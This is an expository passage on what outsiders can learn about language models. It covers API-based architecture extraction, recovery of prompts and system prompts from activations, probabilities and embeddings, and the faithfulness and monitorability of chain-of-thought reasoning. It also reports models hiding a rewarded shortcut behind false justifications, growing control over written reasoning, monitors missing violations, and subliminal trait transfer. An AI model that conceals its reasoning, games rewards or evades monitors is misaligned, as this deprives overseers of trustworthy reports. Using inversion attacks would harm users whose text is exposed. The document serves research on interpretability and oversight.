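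Most companies now give only the log-probability of the token the model wrote, and they no longer let users add a bias. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, worked around these limits with prompts that mix emoji, Braille and several alphabets, after which almost any token might come next. They sampled each prompt repeatedly, kept the tokens that appeared for most of the prompts, and looked for the drop as before. Across 32 open models, their estimates of the hidden size were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. They also used the delay before the first token to estimate the number of layers and the total number of weights, with an average error of about 53% for models above three billion weights.

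The attack needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of weights, which would cost over $200,000 at $1 per million tokens. The restrictions have not stopped the leak, but they have made even a rough version of what cost between $1 and $800 in 2024 far more expensive.

Probabilities also contain information about the prompt, and *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* uses the same low-dimensional structure to recover hidden prompts.

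Another line of work tries to copy a model's behaviour instead of recovering its weights. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) describes how to build a simpler kind of model from the logits of a larger one. The procedure gathers openings and continuations of texts, adding new ones until it can't find any more that raise the rank. According to the paper, some of the structure may show up only in very rare texts that no such search will find. Where the copy matches the original, it gives the same probabilities by a different computation.

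### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block took this possibility to its extreme in 1981. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, which is roughly what the Turing test measures by having a judge converse with a hidden machine. The argument of Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, goes as follows:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
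2. A large enough team could, in principle, list every one in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A simple machine could store the list, find a conversation that begins the way the current one has, and print the next line. It would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed.
4. Such a machine has no intelligence of its own, since its programmers thought of every reply in advance.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence. It also matters how a machine produces its replies.

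The fourth step is the contentious one, and Block defends it with a story about chess. A man plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly, but only by copying each one's moves against the other, so his games are no evidence that he is intelligent. Anyone who only wants to know what happens inside a machine can skip this step. If a table can give the same replies as a machine that reasons, we can't tell from the replies alone which one we have.

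Two programs can add single digits by different methods. One starts at the first digit and counts up by the second, so for 7 + 5 it counts 8, 9, 10, 11, 12. The other looks up row 7, column 5 in a table of 100 entries and finds 12. The programs agree on all 100 possible questions, so even someone who has asked every question can't tell from the answers alone which program gave them.

Asking a new question distinguishes the counting program from the table only if the table lacks the answer. For 23 + 5, the program gives 28 and the table has no entry, but a bigger table could include it. For any limit fixed in advance, some table covers every question within it. Block considers the objection that a fair test would have no fixed length. He replies that people die and so couldn't pass an endless test either, which means we can't require it of everything intelligent.

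Even a longer test can miss a rare error. Suppose a third program adds correctly except that it gives 13 for 7 + 5. A tester who tries 50 of the 100 questions at random has an even chance of missing the error. The odds are much worse for a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 different prompts of a thousand tokens, and any of them could contain a hidden keyword like the one in the Turing Institute's tampered model.

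The other reply is that the table would be too large. A table for adding two-digit numbers needs 10,000 entries (counting 00 to 99), and one for 20-digit numbers needs 10^40. Block estimates that his own example involves roughly 10^1,500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence. That answer works against the definition, but it is much less help to someone studying an actual model, which has to fit on actual computers. At two bytes per weight, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 take up 5.6 terabytes, which is too little to hold a table of Block's conversations.

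Size therefore rules out a pure lookup table, but it doesn't determine which smaller program a model runs. A program could add by counting up or by working column by column and carrying, and neither takes much space. Block also points out that a modest table combined with some tricks might do as well in conversation as most people. And a limit on size is already a fact about the inside of the machine. Block similarly argues that anyone who defines intelligence as replying sensibly without an explosive amount of searching has agreed that behaviour alone isn't enough.

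### How both results can be true

Fefferman's theorem compares networks of one known kind using their outputs for every numerical input, while Block's argument covers any machine tested on a finite list of inputs. The adding programs show that each difference matters.

Two tanh networks that meet Fefferman's conditions can both give the right sum, scaled to fit between −1 and 1, for all 100 pairs of digits and still have very different weights, since many networks can pass through the same 100 points. But over all pairs of numbers, including pairs like 7.3 and 5.1, their answers must differ somewhere unless the networks are the same apart from reordering and sign flips. If the kind of network is known, its answers to every possible input therefore determine its weights, up to those changes.

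Even with unlimited inputs, the ambiguity returns if we allow other kinds of program. One program might run the network as it stands. Another might take very different steps, adding up enough terms of a power series to match the network's outputs to any precision we like.

An outsider studying a language model may know from the company that it is a transformer, which narrows down the candidates, but many settings of a transformer's weights give identical outputs. Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so the outsider can't test inputs halfway between two tokens, and nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Even if someone recovered every weight, people could still disagree about what the network is doing.

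In the example of the animal that spins webs, an outsider could try many related prompts. Suppose there are 20 ways to describe a spider and 20 facts to ask about. A model that links each description directly to each fact needs 400 links, while one that first forms a representation of a spider needs only 40. Correct answers to all 400 questions would suggest the second explanation because it's simpler, but they wouldn't prove it, since a model with billions of weights has room for 400 links and training doesn't always find the simplest solution.

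## Recovering the input from internal states and outputs

A model's weights are the same for every prompt, so even a perfect copy of them doesn't show what somebody asked on a particular occasion. An observer can try to recover the prompt from the model's activations, probabilities or answer. This often works for short prompts, and a 2025 proof shows that in theory a single activation almost always determines the whole prompt. But recovering the prompt may reveal little about what the model did with it.

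### Why different prompts give different states

A function is *injective* if different inputs never give the same output. Doubling a number is injective, but squaring isn't, because 3 and −3 both give 9, so you can't tell from the 9 which number was squared.

A language model turns each prompt into an activation at the last position of its last layer. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that collisions, where different prompts produce the same activation, have zero probability in an idealised model. This holds even though some of the model's steps map different inputs to the same output. For example, rescaling activations to a fixed length makes (2, 1) and (4, 2) identical.

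A new toy model shows why. Each word has a number, *a* for cat and *b* for dog. The state at each position is the current word's number plus *w* times the state at the position before. The prompt "cat dog" therefore ends at *b* + *wa*, and "dog cat" ends at *a* + *wb*. The difference is:

(*b* + *wa*) − (*a* + *wb*) = (*b* − *a*)(1 − *w*)

The prompts collide only if *a* = *b* or *w* = 1. If cat is 1, dog is 2 and *w* is 0.1, they end at 2.1 and 1.2. If *w* is 1, both end at 3 and the order of the words is lost.

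The proof for real models has five steps:

1. A transformer adds, multiplies, divides, and applies smooth functions such as exponentials. Functions built this way are *real-analytic*, which means that a power series describes them exactly near any point. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final states is therefore a real-analytic function of the weights.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. In the toy, the squared distance is (*b* − *a*)²(1 − *w*)². It is zero only on two flat sheets in the three-dimensional space of possible weights.
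3. To rule out "zero everywhere", it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If they differ in length or in their last token, we can switch off everything except the last token's embedding and position. Otherwise, we can set an attention head to copy information from the first place where they differ.
4. Training starts from random weights, and a random point has zero probability of landing on a set with no volume. There are finitely many prompts up to any maximum length, so this holds for all pairs of prompts at once.
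5. Each training step moves the weights by a smooth rule. Outside another set with no volume, this rule can stretch or bend a small region of possible weights but can't flatten it. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is therefore still zero.

An engineer could still create a collision, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof also does not cover activation functions with sharp corners, such as ReLU. It rules out only exact collisions, so two prompts could still produce states that differ by a trillionth.

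### Collision tests and rounding

To see how far apart the states are in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, other web pages and computer code through six kinds of language model, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They found no collisions, which they defined as states less than 0.000001 apart, among the resulting 5 billion or so pairs of texts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. The team then added every possible next token to each of the ten texts whose states were closest together. For Gemma 3 1B, they compared more than 343 billion pairs and again found no collisions.

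The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round their numbers. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) notes that the proof also doesn't cover some common training shortcuts, such as capping the size of an update. With rounding, some prompts must produce the same final state once prompts are long enough, because there are more possible prompts than states. The final state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each allow about 10^19,728 different states, while the model's 128,255 tokens allow about 10^20,432 prompts of 4,000 tokens. Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, however, and two sensible texts may never share a state.

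Collisions become more common when a model's states are rounded more coarsely. When von Strauss rounded the states of a Llama 3.1 8B model, no two texts in the sample collided at 8 bits per number, but 1,713 pairs did at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding a model's *weights* to 4 bits, but that is a different test because a model with rounded weights can still produce finely graded states.

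In the toy example, rounding the final state can erase part of the input. If fish is 3 and *w* is 0.1, "dog fish cat" ends at 1.32 and "cat fish cat" ends at 1.31. The digits represent the words in reverse order, so rounding to one decimal place loses the first word and both texts become 1.3.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, finds the only prompt that fits a model's internal states. An observer needs the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer to use it. The algorithm works because the state at each position depends only on the current token and the ones before it.

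Suppose the observer has the states 2, 3.2 and 1.32 from the toy model:

- **First token.** Cat would give 1, dog 2 and fish 3. The state is 2, so the token is dog.
- **Second token.** After "dog", cat would give 1.2, dog 2.2 and fish 3.2. The state is 3.2, so the token is fish.
- **Third token.** After "dog fish", cat would give 1.32, dog 2.32 and fish 3.32. The state is 1.32, so the token is cat.

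This takes at most nine tries, while testing every three-word text could take 27. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token prompt needs at most a million tries, although there are about 10^94 possible prompts. Errors in the states don't change the result as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

SIPIT also uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying the tokens in random order took more than an hour. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so recovery didn't depend on the prompts being sensible English. SIPIT also recovered every 10-token prompt from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, though this took about nine minutes per prompt.

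Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search with the same access. For each position, they start with an embedding that needn't belong to any real token and adjust it until the model produces nearly the right state. They then look up the nearest real tokens and test them one by one. On 10-token prompts to GPT-2 Small, they recovered 66.9% exactly with up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5% with up to 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates. They credit the longer list of candidates, but more adjustments also helped, since 2,000 adjustments with the shorter list gave about 84%.

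On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them, while the two versions of the newer method recovered 73 and 96 and took 27 to 47 times as long. Most of the newer method's mistakes involved very common tokens such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings are crowded together. It was better at recovering names and digits than these common tokens, and names and digits are usually what an eavesdropper wants. Mistakes are also easy to spot, because the model's state for a wrong token doesn't match the state the observer has.

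Both methods need the states at every position. The proof implies that the last position's state is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt from it efficiently. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to rebuild texts from that state alone. For a Llama model with about a billion weights, the decoder got 34.8% of the tokens right in 16-token texts. In 512-token texts it got only 5.3% right, barely more than the 4.67% for a smaller, untrained network. Badger limited the training to about 96 hours on one older type of GPU, and a larger effort might recover more.

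A single state can hold more. Badger also trained transformers specifically to preserve their input, and a decoder could then recover 95.4% of the tokens in 256-token texts. Training a model only to predict the next token does little to reward keeping the whole text in a form that is easy to recover.

### Hidden prompts from probabilities and answers

Many chatbots add a hidden prompt from the company before the user's message. Outsiders who want to read it rarely have access to the model's activations. But the model's output probabilities reveal its final activation up to a change of coordinates, so they should contain much of the same information about the prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the injectivity proof to these probabilities.

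In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a second language model, called an inverter, to reconstruct a prompt from the probabilities the first model gave to every possible next token. The inverter recovered 27% of prompts exactly from Llama 2 7B and 23% from the chat version. It needed almost all of the 32,000 probabilities, because even very unlikely tokens carry information about the prompt. An inverter given only the model's written answers recovered no prompts exactly.

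Some of the inverter's mistakes were fluent, specific and plausible. One prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. The inverter recovered the form of the question but replaced the author, book and prize with J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* improves on this by using the probabilities from many steps of the answer. It uses the low-dimensional structure of the logits to compress each step's probabilities to about as many numbers as the model's activation has. Later steps help because a model may not refer to part of its prompt until later in its answer. In one example, the prompt was "Tell me about a time when you felt afraid." The inverter predicted "scared" until the model's answer reached the word "fear", then recovered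 "afraid".

| Prompts to Llama 2 Chat | Recovered exactly by the best earlier method | Recovered exactly using many steps |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 23% | 51% |
| Requests for code | 17% | 60% |
| Conversations about helpfulness and harm | 7% | 13% |

With the same settings, the method recovered 45% of general instructions from Llama 2 Chat but only 33% from the newer Llama 3 Instruct. An inverter trained on one model also worked poorly on others. Company-style hidden prompts were much harder to recover, scoring about 8 and 11 out of 100 for phrase overlap on two test sets, compared with 79 for ordinary instructions. On Llama 2 without chat training, a well-chosen request to repeat the prompt recovered more of the code prompts than the inverter did. The attack also needs detailed probabilities, which most companies no longer provide.

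An answer doesn't always determine the prompt, since "Bogotá" answers both "What is the capital of Colombia?" and "What is the largest city in Colombia?" In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) still recovered many prompts, each from a single answer, by training a model to write text backwards, predicting each previous token instead of the next one. They trained it first on text from the target model, then on 400 real prompts with the target's answers. It recovered 65% of test prompts exactly for a small Qwen chat model and 17% for Llama 2 7B Chat.

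The test prompts came from the same collection as the 400 training prompts. Training on a different collection lowered the phrase-overlap score for the Qwen model from 63 to 26, so some of the original success probably came from learning what prompts in that collection look like.

### Text from embeddings

Search systems often store each document as an embedding, here a list of numbers that represents a whole text rather than a single token. Some organisations keep only the embeddings, assuming that nobody can turn them back into text. A 2023 method called vec2text showed that this assumption is unsafe. It guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the real one and revises the guess. In its best setting, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

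Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted vec2text to newer commercial embeddings and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With up to five revisions, it recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts, 24.5% of general instructions and 9.8% of code snippets from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring capitalization and spaces at either end. The health prompts may have been easier because many used stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how often their system would guess right without the embedding, so it isn't clear how much of the recovered text came from the embedding rather than familiar phrasing.

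Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, a 2025 method that uses a small number of leaked embeddings to learn how to translate between the victim's embeddings and the attacker's own. Zero2Text, from 2026, needs no leaked examples. An ordinary language model proposes sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings best match the target. Both attacks require query access to the embedding model, but not its weights.

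### What a recovered prompt leaves out

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a company storing a model's internal states is, in effect, storing its users' text. That is a sensible rule for privacy, at least when somebody who gets the states could also get the weights. They also mention implications for transparency, and it is tempting to take this further:

1. A model's state determines its prompt.
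2. The prompt and the weights determine everything the model computes before it picks a token.
3. So anyone with the state and the weights can, in principle, work out the whole computation.
4. So the model is transparent.

Rounding, missing states and the amount of computation the search requires all weaken the first step in practice. But even if we grant the first three steps, the fourth doesn't follow, because knowing the prompt doesn't tell us how the model processed it. In the spider example, an observer would recover the same prompt however the model arrived at the number eight. They could run the model again and record every activation, but they would have the same unexplained numbers as anyone who knew the prompt from the start.

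The proof of injectivity applies even to the random weights a model has before training, so a model can be injective without having learned anything. Similarly, the toy model's final state, 1.32, is a perfect record of "dog fish cat", although the toy has done nothing except encode the words.

The arrangement of the information also matters. If we scrambled a model's activations by a complicated but reversible rule, the prompt would still be recoverable in principle, but the next layer would probably produce nonsense because it was trained on the original arrangement. An account of what the model is doing has to explain which information the later layers can use. Injectivity can't show this, because the map from prompts to activations is equally injective after scrambling.

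This affects how to interpret probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from activations. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that when a probe fails, the information isn't missing from the state. But the same reasoning makes a probe's success weaker evidence that the model computed the property. For example, any state that determines the prompt also determines whether the prompt has an odd number of letters. A powerful enough decoder could rebuild the prompt and count the letters itself, even if the model never did. Tools that translate activations into sentences have a similar problem, because they can produce accurate descriptions by restating the prompt.

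## What written reasoning and self-reports reveal

A recovered prompt shows what went into a model but not what the model did with it. Evidence of that can come from the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer, or from asking a model to explain its answer afterwards. This evidence is the easiest to read because it is already in words, but it can leave out how the model reached its answer or describe steps the model never took.

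### Reasoning that does some of the work

Each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so the model can use its written reasoning to compute an answer. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". It may have needed the written 340 and 68 to get 408, or it may have computed 408 before writing anything and included the steps because its training examples had them.

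An observer can test this by changing the 68 to 78 and letting the model continue from there. A model that relies on its written steps should then answer 418, while one that already had the answer should still answer 408. Lanham and colleagues ran tests like this on Claude models in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they cut the reasoning short, put mistakes into the middle steps, or reworded it. If the answer stays the same without the second half of the reasoning, the model didn't need it. If rewording changes the answer, the model was using something in the text besides its ordinary meaning.

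These tests can mislead, since a model that still answers 408 may have ignored the text or may have noticed that 17 × 4 isn't 78. The results also don't carry over from one case to another because, according to *Lie to Me*, faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure.

Reasoning is *faithful* if the steps it gives match the ones the model actually used, which is roughly the definition in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). An answer can depend on reasoning that isn't fully faithful. For example, a note in the prompt might suggest that the answer is B. The model then writes an argument for B on other grounds and picks B based on that argument. Editing the argument might well change the answer, so the answer depends partly on it. But the argument doesn't mention the note that led the model to argue for B.

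*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about *process* (what steps a model took or what topics it considered) from questions about *influence* (why it gave the answer it did). The argument for B could be a good record of the process without showing why the model gave its answer. The paper also grades how necessary the reasoning is on several levels, whereas earlier work treated it as either necessary or not.

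### Planted hints

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they can't check whether its written reasoning gives the real cause. One solution is to introduce a known cause. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models test questions along with hints about the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

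Suppose a model answers 100 questions, then answers them again with hints pointing to options it didn't choose the first time. If 40 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those cases, the disclosure rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because a model has no reason to mention a hint it didn't use. A few of the 40 answers might have switched without the hint, since models choose tokens partly at random.

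In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the shortcut. A false justification is worse than an omission because it gives a reader who trusts it a specific wrong belief about why the model chose the answer.

Later work suggests that it is easy to read too much into the 25% figure. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. A model that sees a hint for B and then looks for evidence for B may describe that search accurately without mentioning the hint. The hint test therefore measures how often models disclose a particular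 influence, and it doesn't show that the remaining 75% of the reasoning was invented. For someone checking whether a model cheated, though, whether it disclosed the hint may be all that matters.

Models trained to reason at length seem to disclose more than ordinary ones. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison that found this for QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek R1, but that comparison used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, in which the user appears to favour an answer.

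Hints are also artificial, and models might treat them differently from the influences present in normal use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* therefore looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. Suppose somebody asks a model whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine and, in a separate conversation, whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube. If the model says yes both times, with a sensible-sounding argument for each answer, one of the arguments must be wrong. One such pair could be a simple mistake, but if it happens over many pairs, the model probably leans towards saying yes and produces arguments to fit. The paper found that models trained to reason were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

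### Why hard problems leave a written trail

The strongest reason to take written reasoning seriously is the transformer's architecture. Information inside the network moves only from earlier layers to later ones, even when attention carries it between positions. If a model works something out in its last layer, it can get the result back to the first layer only by writing it down as a token.

This limits how much a model can do without writing. The small Gaperon model mentioned earlier has 32 layers. If a problem takes 100 steps that must happen in order, and each step needs at least one layer, the model needs at least four passes and has to carry its intermediate results from one pass to the next through the text. Each token from Llama 3.1's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so a complicated intermediate result takes many tokens to write.

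Companies already use this text to monitor their models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning of models such as GPT-5 Thinking can be far more effective than monitoring only their actions and outputs. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere recommended investing in such monitoring alongside other safety methods. They called it imperfect and possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

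The argument from architecture has two gaps. First, it applies only to problems that are too long for one pass, and a model can do many things in one pass, including answering the question about the spider. Second, it shows that the model must write something, but not that the text must mean the same thing to the model as it does to a reader. This second problem seems not to have arisen in practice yet. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of the model concealing reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of the model evading monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

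### More work without writing

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute track what they call *monitorability*, the extent to which a monitor can catch an AI system doing something undesirable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), they conclude that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The institute published a summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), on the same day in December.

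One test measures the hardest maths problems a model can solve without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). The best result from the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but the gap is large. A monitor reading Astra's text for a 20-minute problem can no longer assume that the model needed to write it.

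In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied two abilities that should make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, which are solving problems without writing out its reasoning and controlling what the written reasoning contains. They found that models get better at solving problems without written reasoning as their *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, falls. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2.

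Pretraining, the stage where a model learns to predict large amounts of text, aims to lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text. Models therefore get better at unwritten reasoning as a by-product of ordinary progress. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by the LessWrong author draganover, collects further evidence that lower perplexity and better unwritten reasoning are strongly correlated, and calls on all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models.

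Some changes of architecture have the same effect. draganover mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes activations through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. If so, the argument from architecture is weaker for Astra, because looping, like writing, can get a result from a late layer back to an early one. Four passes through a 32-layer network give 128 layers' worth of steps, which would be enough for the 100-step problem above without any written reasoning.

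The second ability has changed even faster. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain. It considered this good news because such models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning. Later models have become much better at following these instructions. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed them 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express, in *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Wang and colleagues link the increase to reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, and to training on text written by other models.

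Models that can control their written reasoning don't necessarily do so. The UK institute told models explicitly what to leave out, and they still found this hard to keep up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Its report gives no figure for how often models control their reasoning in normal use. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors, according to the Russian business outlet Инк. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies. It also found that Astra, though harder to read than its predecessor, was less likely to break security and safety rules overall.

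Giving a monitor access to a model's written reasoning can make it miss more violations. In a 2026 test, the UK institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to check records of GPT-6 Astra's actions during a security simulation for violations. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. Exame, which reports the figures, notes that OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the increase or give the number of records compared. Plausible explanations may have made bad actions look acceptable, or the two closely related models may share the same blind spots. Other studies from the same year found cases where reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. Together, these results suggest that the value of written reasoning depends a good deal on the person or model reading it.

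Developers could slow the trend by using smaller models that reason at greater length. Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with long reasoning sometimes matched a stronger model that wrote less. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power, which raises costs for a company that answers millions of requests.

### Whether a model knows more than its observers

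An observer can also ask a model about itself directly, rather than read what it writes as it works. Suppose we ask the model from the spider example whether it thought of a spider before answering "eight", and it says yes. We learn very little from this answer, because a person or a different model would say the same after reading only the prompt.

A model's self-reports would be valuable if it had *privileged access* to facts about itself. A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report the fact and an observer could not have inferred it from the model's behaviour. One way to test for this is to compare what the model can report about itself with what a well-informed outsider can infer.

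In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict properties of its own answers to prompts it hadn't yet seen, such as whether the answer would begin with a vowel. They trained a second model to predict the same things about the first, using the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better, at least on simple tasks, so it must have used information that wasn't in the record.

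A model's advantage in predicting its own answers could have a modest source, however. When asked how it would answer a question, it can begin to answer internally and report the result, much as a person can predict whether they would laugh at a joke by thinking of the joke. Another model that tried this would get its own answer instead. The experiment therefore shows that a model can predict its answers better than another model can, but leaves open whether it has any information about how it produces them.

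Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, put questions about the how. They trained models to describe three things in ordinary language:

- what information a particular internal pattern represents
- what happens to the output when somebody changes an activation
- which words in a prompt influenced the answer

Existing interpretability methods supplied the correct answers for training. In the spider example, a question of the third kind might be whether the word "webs" mattered. A researcher can check by removing the word and running the model again.

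With tens of thousands of examples, the models learned to answer new questions of these kinds reasonably well. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the different model was considerably more capable. Li and colleagues attribute part of the success to privileged access. As the quarter-turn example showed, the numbers in an activation mean nothing without their corresponding weights. A plausible mechanical reason for the advantage is that a model's own later layers already fit its activations, while another model would have to learn an unfamiliar arrangement from scratch.

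These explanations can only be as good as the methods that produced the training answers. If a method mislabels an internal pattern, a model can learn to repeat the wrong label fluently. The result also concerns specially trained models, so it isn't evidence that an ordinary chatbot is accurate when a user asks why it said something.

### Injected concepts

A more direct test is to change a model's activations and ask whether it notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, told models that he might inject "thoughts" into their activations. On some trials he added an internal pattern associated with a concept, and on control trials he added nothing. The models sometimes correctly reported an injection and named the concept. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed an injected pattern for text in all caps. Some other models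 could also do this, though less often, and even Opus 4.1 missed more injections than it caught.

Opus 4.1 reported an injection immediately, before it had written anything about capital letters, so the information must have come from its activations rather than its text. The timing matters because injecting a concept usually makes a model write about it. A model that noticed it kept mentioning capital letters could conclude that somebody had interfered with it, but any reader of the same text could do so too, without privileged access.

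*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar task. The prompt tells the model that half the trials contain an injected thought about a specific word, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The paper scores detection and naming separately, and has another score for naming alone. Separating them is sensible because an injected concept can steer a model towards the right word even if the model hasn't detected anything.

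Experiments need control trials, in which nothing is injected, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by always saying yes. In 100 trials, half of them controls, a model that always says yes is right 50 times. A second model that says yes in 10 of the injection trials and none of the controls is right 60 times. Its score is only slightly higher, but a positive self-report from a model like this is good evidence of an injection, because all 10 of its yeses are correct. A negative self-report is almost uninformative, since 40 of its 90 noes are wrong.

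This experiment comes closest of those in this section to showing that a self-report can be true *because* of the state it describes, since the report changes to match when the researcher changes the activation. But the experiment supports only a small part of what a model may say. Opus 4.1 also described the injected concept as overly intense and unnaturally prominent. Lindsey warns that these details may be embellishments with no basis in the model's internal state, probably prompted by the wording of the task. A reader who saw only the transcript couldn't tell which details were confabulated.

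Injected patterns are also very different from ordinary ones, because they are artificial and the prompt tells the model to look for them. A model that can detect an injected pattern may still be unable to say which of its usual patterns led to an answer, especially if it can report on only some of its activations. Lindsey also cautions that it isn't obvious how definitions of "introspection" from philosophy or cognitive science apply to the mechanisms of a transformer.

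### Traits that pass through numbers

Reasoning and self-reports are useful only when a reader can understand them. A model's output can also carry information about the model that no reader can see. Cloud and colleagues found a case of this in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which researchers give one model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and an unrelated task, such as continuing the sequence 845, 778, 982. They then train a second model, the student, on the teacher's numbers. The numbers contain no references to cats, but the student sometimes picks up the obsession. When asked for its favourite animal, it may reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

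A toy model with two weights, *p* and *q*, shows how this can happen. When asked for a number, it gives *p* + *q*, and when asked about cats, it responds with a level of enthusiasm, its cat score, equal to *p*. Teacher and student both start with *p* = 1 and *q* = 1, so each gives the number 2 and has a cat score of 1. If the teacher's *p* is raised to 2, its cat score rises to 2 and its number to 3.

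We train the student only to give the number 3. Both weights affect the number equally, so training raises them equally, to 1.5 each. The student's cat score is now 1.5, which is half of the teacher's increase, even though the training included no questions about cats.

A student with a different origin can learn something else from the same number. Suppose it computes its number as *q* − *p* and starts with *p* = 1 and *q* = 3, so it also begins with the number 2, and with a cat score of 1. Training it to give 3 raises *q* and lowers *p* by the same amount, and its cat score falls.

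| Model | *p* | *q* | Number | Cat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Student of the same origin, after training | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Student of a different origin, after training | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

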